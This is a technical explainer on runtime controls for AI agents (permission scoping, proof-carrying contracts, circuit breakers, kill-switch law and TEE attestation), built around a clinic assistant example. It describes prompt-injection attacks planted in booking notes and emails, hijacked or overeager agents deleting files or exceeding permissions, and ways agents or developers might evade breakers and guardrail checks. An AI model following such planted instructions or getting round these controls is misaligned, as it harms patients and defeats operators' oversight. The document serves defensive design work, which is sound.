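When one agent passes a task to another, the receiving agent gets only the permissions that appear in both agents' scopes, and it inherits the prohibitions of both. If a clinic's assistant passes a question to a billing agent, the billing agent cannot access medical records that the assistant could not access. Muruaga proves that the damage an agent can do never grows as authority passes down such a chain, provided spending and other budgets also carry over.

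On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, the full list of forbidden pairs of actions blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The second result is more useful, because the engine is certain to block every theft in a benchmark if they all need a pair it forbids. Writing a complete list is the difficult part, and an operator may not notice that a pair is missing.

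Muruaga also simulated a fully compromised agent by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Across 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, the engine stopped every attempt to send data or money out. Without the engine, 75% to 100% of these attempts succeeded, depending on the setting. The restrictions also blocked legitimate work. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 if a simulated person could approve actions that the engine held.

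The clinic would have this problem whenever an assistant needed to read a record and email the patient's family doctor. Muruaga lets the operator allow a forbidden pair by declaring a task at the start of a session. But a hijacked assistant could then send the record to somebody else, unless another rule fixes the recipient. The engine also keeps no history between sessions, so an agent can read a record in one session and email it in the next. Muruaga's own tests include an attack that succeeds this way.

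### Proof-Carrying Contracts

The engines above need someone to write rules for which calls may run. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a paper from October 2026, proposes instead that the parties write a contract whose clauses state what must remain true, and that the agent prove each call keeps those clauses true. A program called the Airlock runs the agent in isolation, checks its proofs and carries out the calls that pass. Both parties can use attestation to confirm which software the Airlock is running.

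The paper's example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. It releases the fee when the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses, or 30 days pass, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the fee. A rating requires judgement, so the parties choose an AI model and a prompt when they sign, and agree to accept the model's verdicts.

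In the paper's example, the agent first tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no proof can succeed. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded answer. It then finds the Aurora, rated 8, and books a night for 900 euros. Later it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock rejects the call because that address is not the consulate's. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the commission or the malicious instruction, because neither helps the agent prove a false statement.

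For each call, the Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove. Let C(s) mean that the records s satisfy the clauses, and let v be the part of the records that the agent can see. The tool's model, D(i, s, s′), lists every state s′ that could arise while the tool runs on input i, starting from s. The statement is:

If an active state s satisfies C and has View(s) = v, then D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and every such s′ also satisfies C.

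The proof must therefore hold for everything the agent cannot see and for every answer the outside service might give. The requirement that some s′ exists prevents the agent from making a call that the model does not cover. Without this requirement, the statement would hold for such a call because there would be nothing to check.

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a second night for at most 600, including fees. According to the model, commitments stay between 900 and 1,500 euros during the call. The proof is simple arithmetic, since 1,500 is below the 2,000 limit. A third night at up to 600 could bring the total to 2,100, so no proof exists and the agent has to find a cheaper room, without anyone having to set a limit per night.

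Other proofs could be much harder to find, but a short program can still check them. An ordinary policy engine must compute each verdict itself, so its rules have to be simple enough for a program to decide. The Airlock can enforce clauses that no general method can decide, as long as the agent can find a proof for the specific call.

The records may change while the agent looks for a proof. Between calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step that reads the records and closes the contract if the deadline is near. Each request sets a limit on how many of these steps may run before the call, and its proof must cover any changes those steps could make. If the proof takes longer than the limit allows, the request expires.

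The paper proves two guarantees for any agent, including a malicious one. The first, commitment, is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, even during a call. The second, completion, is that the Airlock can pay the fee only if the goal holds when payment begins, and can otherwise end the contract only under the agreed conditions. If there is a deadline, the Airlock starts one of these procedures by then. Even with both guarantees, the family may not get a trip, because the agent may never find suitable rooms.

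The guarantees rest on seven assumptions, which correspond closely to the five premises for a control layer.

| Assumption | How it might fail on the trip | Related premise |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only true statements. | A bug lets a false proof through. | Correct judgement |
| The tool models include every state that can arise. | A booking records a charge above the stated maximum. | Correct judgement |
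| The records describe the world correctly. | A hotel charges a fee that never reaches the records. | Correct judgement |
| The clauses express the protection the parties want. | The hotel nights do not match the flight. | Scope as meant |
| The Airlock runs as specified. | It checks a proof for one hotel and books another. | Unaltered check |
| The control step starts the contract within its clauses and keeps it there. | The refund procedure starts too late. | Safe stopping |
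| The agent can act only through the Airlock. | It logs in to the booking site directly. | Complete mediation |

A tool model must include every state that occurs, though it may also include states that never do. An extremely broad model is safe but can make the tool useless. For example, if the model of a booking allowed any fee, the agent could never prove that a room fits the budget.

Isolation lets engineers write these tool models without studying the agent. If the agent could change the mailbox while a tool was reading it, the tool's model would have to include everything the agent might do there. Because the agent can't interfere, engineers can justify each model once, and the justification holds for every agent. The proposed sandbox has no network connection, except to the company that runs the agent's language model if the contract allows it. That company would then see whatever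 the agent sends it.

The authors checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This gives good reason to believe that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but it provides no evidence that a real booking service fits its model. They did not measure how much time or money agents need to find proofs, though they propose recording search and checking times and how often requests expire before these steps finish. Without those measurements, it is unclear whether the method is practical for difficult clauses. For the clinic's refund limit, an ordinary engine can do the same arithmetic without asking the assistant for a proof.

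### A permitted call with a wrong purpose

All of these checks can allow a harmful action that stays within their rules. Suppose the clinic's assistant may text patients, and someone plants an instruction in a booking's notes that makes it falsely tell a patient the clinic has cancelled her appointment. The checks allow the text because the tool is permitted, the number is hers and the message is short enough.

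Attacks often survive this way. Of the attacks that *Sapien*'s policies failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning, usually the content of a file, message or answer. Muruaga's engine likewise let through 60.4% of the InjecAgent attacks that do direct harm, because they needed only one permitted action.

A defender of runtime checks can correctly answer that the engine did its job, since the written scope allowed the message. That answer leaves the argument for the written scope intact, but the patient still missed her appointment because the scope failed to forbid something its writers meant to forbid.

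The scope can match the purpose more closely if it covers only the current task. In Muruaga's design, the operator or user declares at the start of a session which actions and resources the task needs. Together with the engine's other checks, this reduced the success rate of attempts to delete things from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attempts to manipulate records such as calendars and payments from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same kind of action as the user's own task, as when an agent that has to create one calendar event also creates another.

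Sapien can add an AI judge that answers a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular document. An attacker may fool the judge, but the fixed rules still limit which tool the agent uses and who receives the message. Proof-Carrying Contracts uses judges for hotel ratings in much the same way, and acknowledges that a hotel could write its description to sway the judge.

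A human reviewer might notice a wrong purpose that the rules miss. But Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with a lot of context to read and little time may approve actions without properly checking them. An attacker can also lead an agent to the point of approval through steps that each look innocent. The receptionist would see a text about a cancelled appointment, which is a normal message for a clinic to send.

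Prepared replies can help here too. If the messaging tool accepts only a booking and a prepared message, the engine can refuse to send "your appointment is cancelled" unless the booking is marked as cancelled. The engine then checks a fact instead of judging purpose, as the cancellation gate did when the airline customer lied. A personal explanation to a patient would still need a monitor that reads text.

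## Circuit breakers: when to stop and how to resume

A planted instruction that makes the clinic's assistant send one false cancellation text can make it send two hundred, because each text passes the same checks as the first. A circuit breaker limits the repetition by reacting to totals, such as cancellation texts per hour. This reduces the damage from a repeated error, though it doesn't make the checks on each text more accurate. Using a breaker also assumes that stopping leaves the system in a safe state.

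Software engineers, stock exchanges and AI researchers use the name for three different mechanisms.

### Closed, open and half-open

In software, a circuit breaker controls when one program can send requests to another that keeps failing. Suppose the clinic's booking page requests a confirmation from a payment service and gets no response. If the page keeps trying, its requests pile up, the page slows down for everyone, and the extra traffic makes it harder for the payment service to recover. A breaker between the two programs prevents this by switching between three states, whose names come from electrical wiring, where current flows only through a closed circuit.

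```
 +--------+   failures pass the threshold    +------+
 | CLOSED | -------------------------------> | OPEN |
 +--------+                                  +------+
      ^                                       |    ^
      |                         waiting time  |    |  a trial
      |                         has passed    |    |  request fails
      |                                       v    |
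      |     trial requests succeed        +-----------+
      +---------------------------------- | HALF-OPEN |

+-----------+
```

While the breaker is closed, it passes every request and counts failures. While it is open, it returns an error immediately, without contacting the service. After a set time it becomes half-open and lets a few trial requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

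A control layer can use the same states but needs different conditions for leaving the open one. An overloaded server often recovers by itself, so a timer is a sensible trigger for a trial. Waiting does not remove a planted instruction from a booking's notes, so somebody has to find the cause before the trial begins. The trial is also riskier, because an assistant that fails might send a dose to a parent, while a payment service that fails returns another error message. A member of staff should therefore read the assistant's outputs during the trial before anyone else does.

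### Market halts and Knight Capital

Stock exchanges halt trading to give people time to understand what is happening. Under rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved in 2012, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, whatever the time. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020.

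A separate rule covers individual shares. Each share has a price band around its recent average. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes, so a problem with one company doesn't have to stop the whole market. Traders also know every threshold and waiting time in advance.

These rules do not protect a firm from its own software. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital, an American broker, a technician installing new trading code missed one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, that server ran an old function that kept sending orders because it no longer registered which ones had already gone through. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and it lost over $460 million. The index hardly moved that day, so it came nowhere near triggering a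 market-wide halt.

Before trading began, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed those emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them. During the incident, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. Knight also had limits on the capital it was willing to risk, but it had no automatic control that applied them to outgoing orders. If the losses built up evenly, a breaker that stopped all orders after five minutes would have kept them to about $51 million and let staff look for the cause without losing another $10 million every minute.

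### Representation rerouting

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the "circuit breakers" of AI research, which have no threshold and no reset. The method, representation rerouting, trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to write something harmful.

The researchers trained a copy of a model on two sets of text. One set paired harmful requests with harmful replies, which a model without safety training had written. The other contained ordinary conversations and refusals, which the copy should continue to handle as before. Let h(x) be the original model's activations on a text x, and h′(x) the copy's. For the harmful texts, the training minimises

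L₁ = max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x))).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. L₁ therefore reaches zero once the copy's activations no longer resemble the original's. For the ordinary texts, the training minimises the distance between the two:

L₂ = ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖.

The total loss is a weighted sum of L₁ and L₂, and the weight shifts from L₁ to L₂ during training. If the trained copy starts a harmful reply, the reply tends to turn into nonsense.

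Zou and colleagues reported that the method cut compliance with harmful requests under a range of attacks by 87% for Mistral-7B and by 90% for Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss of general ability. Researchers who later tested it against stronger attacks disputed its robustness. Even at the reported rates, the method only makes harmful text less likely, as other safety training does. It cannot suspend a system whose errors are mounting, and a clinic that rents its model cannot retrain it this way.

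### A breaker for the clinic's assistant

The clinic first has to choose what to count. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends watching for spikes in the rate of agents' calls, unusually large data transfers and repeated denials of permission. The clinic could count refunds, text messages, calls that the policy engine denies and replies that its monitor flags as out of scope. A sudden rise in flagged replies may mean that someone is attacking the assistant or that an update has changed its behaviour.

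A breaker can react only to what it measures. RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes the property company Zillow, whose pricing model overvalued homes in 2021 without crashing. By the time Zillow closed its home-buying business that November, it had lost more than $500 million. Each price was a normal output for a pricing model, so a count of out-of-scope outputs would have stayed at zero. Zillow would have needed a breaker that tracked the difference between what it paid for homes and what it could sell them for.

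Suppose the clinic's monitor has a false alarm rate of 1%, and the breaker trips when at least 8 of 200 outputs carry a flag. If every output is in scope and the false alarms are independent, a window of 200 outputs has two flags on average. The probability of at least eight is

P = Σ C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200 − k), summed from k = 8 to 200,

which is about 0.1%. At 1,000 outputs a day, the assistant fills five windows, so chance alone would trip the breaker about once in 200 days.

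That figure assumes each window starts where the last one ended. A breaker that checks the latest 200 outputs after every new one reacts faster but has many more opportunities to trip. By a standard approximation, it would trip by chance about five times as often, or roughly once every six weeks.

The breaker is much better at detecting a sudden surge than a slow leak. If the monitor also misses 5% of out-of-scope outputs, the chances for a single window are:

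| Share of outputs out of scope | Average flags in 200 outputs | Chance that the breaker trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 3.9 | 4% |
| 5% | 11.4 | 89% |

A fault that puts one output in a hundred out of scope could therefore last for days before the breaker trips. Lowering the threshold would catch the fault sooner but cause more false trips.

False alarms are rarely independent, however, and this makes the 0.1% too low. Suppose each conversation contains four outputs, so a window covers 50 conversations. In 1% of conversations, a patient mentions her painkillers at the start and the monitor flags all four replies. In the rest, it flags none. The false alarm rate is still 1%, and the average window still has two flags, but two unlucky conversations are now enough to trip the breaker. The probability of at least two is

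1 − 0.99^50 − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49 ≈ 8.9%.

This is almost 90 times the earlier figure. With five windows a day, the assistant would stop about every two days for no good reason, and staff would soon start restarting it without checking why it had stopped.

The clinic can avoid this by counting flagged conversations instead of flagged outputs. Eight flagged conversations contain at least eight flagged outputs, so the new rule can never trip the breaker more often than the old one. In the example, the chance of a false trip falls to less than one in a million. However, a single conversation can no longer trip the breaker, so each conversation needs its own limit.

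Counting by conversation helps little when many patients set off the monitor for the same reason. During a week of flu vaccinations, dozens of people might ask whether they can come while taking antibiotics. If this raises the false alarm rate to 3% and the flags are otherwise independent, the original breaker trips in 25% of windows, and counting by conversation lowers that only to 21%. The clinic could raise the threshold for that week, but somebody would have to remember to do it. It could also make the first response to a trip mild enough that a false trip does little harm.

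### Slowing, restricting, isolating and halting

A breaker does not have to stop everything. At the clinic, the possible responses might be:

| Response | What the breaker does | What patients can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Allows one refund every ten minutes | Everything, with some delay |
| Restrict | Removes the refund tool | Ask questions and book slots |
| Isolate one agent | Cancels the telephone assistant's credentials | Use the chat assistant |
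| Halt all | Releases no output from any model | Read a prepared message and telephone the clinic |

Commercial products offer similar steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. The vendor claims that the halt order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, which a buyer would want to test. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill about the largest AI systems, lists throttling, disabling a capability, suspension, shutdown and a move to a backup or an earlier version.

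The right response depends on how bad the next few errors could be and whether anyone can undo them. Too many refunds justify slowing the system down, because the clinic can ask for the money back. If two replies in one afternoon include medicine doses, that justifies switching off free-text replies at once, even if one later turns out to be a false alarm.

To isolate one agent, an operator must be able to tell it apart from the others. If both of the clinic's assistants use the same key to the booking system, cancelling that key stops both. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert tells IT Brew that operators should list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent's work its own identity, so that they can revoke its access separately. Sherlock adds credentials that expire after a set time, so a forgotten agent stops when nobody renews its access.

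Stopping the agent's own program may not be enough, because the work may continue elsewhere. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models. In the clinic's case, the breaker should act at the gate, because once the gate releases nothing, the model can't affect the wallet even if it is still writing.

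### Unfinished work

A halt can interrupt an agent between two related steps. In a Gulf News example, an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so the business has to find out whether it is pending, complete or still possible to stop. In the tests of agent frameworks described earlier, Khan found the same danger in software that reported a cancellation before an action took effect.

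The clinic therefore needs a rule for each kind of unfinished work, and it has to write these rules before the first halt:

| When the halt comes | Possible harm | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The wallet has a refund order but has sent no receipt | The clinic pays twice or never | Look up the order in the wallet before sending anything again |
| The assistant has cancelled an old slot but not booked the new one | The patient has no appointment | Restore the old slot, or have a receptionist finish the booking |
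| The gate is holding a draft reply | The draft goes out hours later, when it may be wrong | Delete the draft |
| A patient is waiting for an answer | She keeps waiting | Send a prepared message with the clinic's number and the emergency number |

The refund rule works only if each order has a unique number that stays the same when the assistant retries it. The wallet can then detect a repeated order and avoid paying it twice. Without that number, a second order for 35 euros looks the same whether it is a mistaken repeat or a refund for another visit.

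An ordinary stop should finish or undo any open steps before the system goes idle. An emergency stop may not leave time for this, so the layer has to keep a list of open steps somewhere that survives the halt. The safe state also includes a prepared message for users. If a man with chest pain writes to the clinic while the assistant is down, an error page could delay him by several minutes.

### Restarting the assistant

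Restarting the assistant should require more authority than stopping it. A mistaken stop means that some patients have to telephone, while a mistaken restart lets the false texts go out again. The clinic could therefore let any member of staff press the stop button but allow only the practice manager to reset the breaker, after the supplier has confirmed the cause. The assistant must have no part in the reset, in line with Zabolotnii's rule that no learned component may alter its own boundary. Designers of smart contracts with a pause function must also decide who may end the pause.

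IT Brew raises two problems. The first is that when a company buys software that includes AI, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the company's head of IT is allowed to trigger the breaker. Their contract should settle this before an incident. The second is that an agent that can escape its other limits might also be able to switch off the breaker. As with the gate, the breaker should run outside the agent's reach, with credentials the agent never holds.

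Suppose the breaker trips one afternoon after the assistant has sent eleven cancellation texts in ten minutes.

1. The breaker removes the messaging tool. Patients can still chat and book.
2. The layer lists the eleven texts and any that are still waiting, and deletes the waiting ones.
3. A receptionist checks the booking records, finds that nine of the eleven appointments still stand, and telephones those nine patients.
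4. The supplier finds the planted instruction in a booking's notes and removes it. It also adds a rule that a cancellation text may go out only if the record shows a cancellation.
5. The supplier replays the eleven requests in a test system. The new rule blocks nine and allows two.
6. The breaker becomes half-open. The assistant drafts new texts, and the receptionist reads each one before it goes out.
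7. The practice manager closes the breaker, and the log records her name and her reason.

The half-open stage needs enough trial texts to reveal a remaining fault. If the fault still affects 5% of texts, the chance that 20 trial texts all look fine is 0.95^20, or 36%. With 60 trial texts it is about 5%. Reading 60 short messages would take the receptionist perhaps half an hour. To rule out a 1% error rate with the same confidence, she would need to read about 300. The clinic may prefer to close the breaker earlier and keep a lower threshold for a few weeks.

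### Steering instead of stopping

A halt also stops useful work. The security company Check Point therefore argues that operators should keep the kill switch as a last resort, according to the Finnish technology site ETN. Check Point distinguishes agents that an attacker has hijacked from agents that are merely too determined to finish their task. It would stop a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, because people cannot react fast enough. It considers overeager agents much more common. When such an agent meets an obstacle, it deletes files, uses a tool it shouldn't or looks for data where it has no permission to search.

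Check Point proposes steering overeager agents. The layer compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers the agent a safe alternative. If the clinic's assistant tried to refund 80 euros, the layer would offer it the option of asking the receptionist for approval. ETN reports that in Check Point's experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as without any security mechanism.

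This result is encouraging because Ray's gate, which blocked calls, considerably lowered its agent's task success. It also fits the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, in which agents that received the reason for a rejection often then did the task correctly. But Check Point sells security products and ran the experiments itself, in a research setting. The difference behind "almost as often" could also be large enough to matter to a busy clinic.

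Steering reduces how often a breaker has to trip, but it cannot replace one. Offering an alternative helps only if the agent is still acting to complete the user's task. A hijacked assistant would ignore the suggestion and try the next forbidden action. The breaker can therefore count rejected suggestions, and if an assistant ignores five safe alternatives in a row, the clinic has good reason to isolate it.

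### Disruption, sabotage and partial faults

Critics of kill switches mostly object that a halt disrupts working services. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that a large organisation runs thousands of connected models and agents, so stopping all of them because of one could do more damage than the incident. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that workflows could fail overnight if a model became unavailable, especially if people trigger the switch too aggressively or without clear standards.

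Both warnings apply mainly to switches that stop a whole model or company. The ThoughtSpot executive recommends knowing which credentials and network paths each agent can use, and revoking access to one system without affecting the others. A graded breaker does something similar. An operator still needs a plan for losing the model entirely, because its provider may halt it. The clinic could keep a simple booking form that uses no AI and test it once a month.

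Another difficulty, Check Point's Charlotte Wilson says in ITPro, is that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, so anyone who wanted to switch it off would first have to find all of it. That is a serious problem for a government facing an attack on its infrastructure, but it matters less to an operator protecting its own accounts. The clinic can stop one assistant from using its wallet without finding every copy of the model.

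An outsider can also trip a breaker on purpose. Under the original rule, one visitor could ask about painkillers until the monitor had flagged eight replies, which would shut down the assistant for everyone. Counting each conversation only once makes this harder, but the visitor can open eight conversations. The clinic could count only one flag per verified patient and put all unverified visitors under a separate breaker. An unverified attacker could then close the chat only to unverified visitors. The clinic should also respond to the first few flags by restricting the conversation they came from. None of this stops an attacker with many stolen patient accounts, but such an attacker could probably do more harm in other ways.

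A circuit breaker can stop a whole system when only part of it has failed. Suppose the clinic has two branches, and a bad update to one branch's calendar makes the assistant's bookings there fail. A breaker that counts failures across both branches may stop all bookings, although those at the other branch would have worked. This is a known problem in software services that divide their data among many servers, where the failure of one server can trip a breaker for all of them.

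The usual answer is a separate breaker for each part. But if the clinic divides its traffic evenly among ten breakers, each takes ten times as long to collect 200 outputs, so a fault that affects every part is detected later. False trips also add up. If each breaker has a 0.1% chance of a false trip in each window, the chance that at least one of the ten trips is about 1% per round of windows. A small clinic would do better with two or three breakers, divided where faults are most likely to differ, such as between payments, messages and conversation.

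An operator that ignores these problems may effectively end up with no breaker. According to ETN, Check Point warns that users start to work around security mechanisms that interrupt them too readily. A receptionist who has restarted the assistant after twenty false trips will probably also restart it after a genuine one.

### Legal duties to be able to stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can detect anomalies, decide not to use the system and override its output. These people must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A button that leaves a patient without an appointment would arguably not meet this requirement. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, Article 14 first applies on 2 December 2027.

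A scheduling assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act. That would change if the clinic used it to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, because the Act lists emergency triage as high-risk. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks continuously and to report serious incidents, but as TechRadar notes, it does not mention a stop button.

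In the United States, the duty exists only in proposals. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

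The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order any of these steps after a "covered incident". These include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system that conceals its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it has complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

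Lieu's bill, as filed in the US House of Representatives, has two weaknesses. First, it excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the Hugging Face breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Second, the bill details how a company can contest an order but gives no criteria for when a halted system may run again, so hospitals or banks that depend on the system would have no way to plan for its return.

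On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

The Senate proposal has made less progress. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wants anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch controlled by the company, not the government. On 16 September 2026, he asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, which blocked the request. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study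 the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. His bill can still take the ordinary route through the Senate, and Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced a separate bill with the same name in the House on 24 September.

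## Attestation: proving which check ran

The clinic's gate, monitor and breaker all run on a server that outsiders can't inspect. Suppose the supplier of the scheduling assistant runs that server and advertises a monitor that blocks medical advice. The monitor makes every reply slower and more expensive, so the supplier might switch it off at busy times or replace it with a cheaper one. A patient who reads that her appointment is on Tuesday at ten can't tell whether the advertised monitor ran, and neither can the clinic's insurer or the regulator. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem with models, where a provider may serve a smaller model than it advertises and the customer sees only the result.

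One of the five premises is that neither the model nor the operator can alter the check unnoticed. Attestation helps outsiders verify this without relying on logs that the supplier could edit.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA as prominent examples. If the hardware works as intended, the supplier can start a program in a TEE but can't alter it afterwards.

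*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a public program f that takes an input x and a secret s and returns r = f(x, s). At the clinic, f would be the program that contains the check, x the patient's question, s the supplier's confidential assistant and r the reply.

1. **Measure the code.** When the TEE loads f, it computes a hash m of the program, called the measurement.
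2. **Commit to the question and the reply.** The program computes d = Hash(x, r).
3. **Sign.** The TEE puts m and d into a statement and signs it with a key that the supplier can't reach. A chain of certificates links that key to the chip maker or the cloud company.
4. **Verify.** The insurer's software checks the signature. It also computes the measurement of the published code and compares it with m, then hashes the question and the reply and compares the result with d.

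If everything matches, the insurer has good evidence that the published program produced this reply to this question. If the supplier runs a weakened monitor, m will be different, and if it edits the reply afterwards, the reply won't match d. The supplier can keep its prompts confidential because the insurer doesn't need s to verify anything.

The measurement is useful only to someone who knows what the measured code does. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with secret code can prove that something ran, but this doesn't by itself show that the code is trustworthy. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by making the check public and keeping only the agent secret. The survey also describes a solution in which a language model inside a TEE inspects the secret code and publishes a score without revealing the code. The insurer would then have to trust that model's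 judgement.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues tested their design on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on chat platforms. They placed the agent and a wrapper program inside a TEE from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent can reach its language model, GPT-5.1, only through a small server in the wrapper, which applies the check to inputs, tool calls and outputs. The TEE measures the wrapper before the developer's private agent loads.

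The researchers tried two checks. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki extracts factual claims from a reply and looks them up on the web. To test the attestation, the researchers changed a line of the check in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. This shows that the software uses hashes and signatures correctly. The trials didn't include the harder test of an agent that tries to get around the check from inside the TEE.

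The TEE made every step slower:

| Step | Average time without TEE | Average time with TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a reply to a chat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing a reply to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds on average, and verifying one took 5. A chat reply with the Llama Guard check took about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5, which most patients would accept. The fact check is slow even without a TEE.

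The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, $0.192 instead of $0.0104. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to memory, because the whole wrapper and its operating system must fit inside the TEE. Their baseline was a very small machine, so the ratio would probably be lower for a supplier that already uses large ones.

### A valid attestation for an unsafe reply

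In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples (a recall of 0.54). The other 46% passed the check, and each could have carried a valid attestation. About 41% of the examples it flagged as unsafe were safe. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise their proof as a proof of safety. If the clinic displayed "verified" beside every reply, a parent might trust a wrong dose more than she would without the label.

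The low recall is a property of the filter, and a developer could attest a better filter in the same way. Attestation also makes test results more useful. Suppose the insurer pays for a test of one version of the clinic's monitor and finds a miss rate of 5%. Attestation lets the insurer confirm that the same version checked a reply to a particular patient this morning, which the test alone can't show. The miss rate may still differ if patients ask different questions than the testers did.

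Publishing the check lets a dishonest developer practise against it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent whose developer finds wording that gets false advice past the check, then presents that advice with valid proofs. They propose that users accept only proofs for checks that researchers have tested heavily. This would make such wording harder to find, but it wouldn't stop a determined developer from searching for it.

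The implementation also leaves three gaps between what a user might infer and what the signature proves.

- **The filter model ran elsewhere.** The code in the TEE sent the text to an outside service and used the verdict it received. The attestation covers the code that made the request, but the user still has to trust the service to run the model it names.
- **Nobody measured the agent.** If the agent can execute commands inside the TEE, it may find a way around the check. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers load only prompts and no executable code, which would exclude many useful agents.
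- **The chat version omits the question from the hash.** Suppose the assistant replies "Yes, that's fine" when a patient asks whether she may arrive ten minutes late. The supplier could display the same signed reply under a question about giving a child a second dose. The general design prevents this by hashing the question and the reply together.

Another approach is to attest the agent's behaviour. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system that attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer stay within limits derived from its authorised job. The system also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. At the clinic, such an attestation might confirm that today's refunds totalled no more than 500 euros. This is closer to what the insurer wants to know, but it relies on the record of refunds, which would omit any payment that bypassed the observer.

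### Preconditions signed by outside institutions

An attested policy engine can still reach a wrong decision if its facts are wrong. The clinic has the facts about refunds in its own records, but the facts needed for riskier actions may be spread across several institutions. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that the agent collect a signed statement for each condition before it may act. The idea comes from how society governs doctors, judges and financial officers, who may reason as they like but must meet formal requirements when they act.

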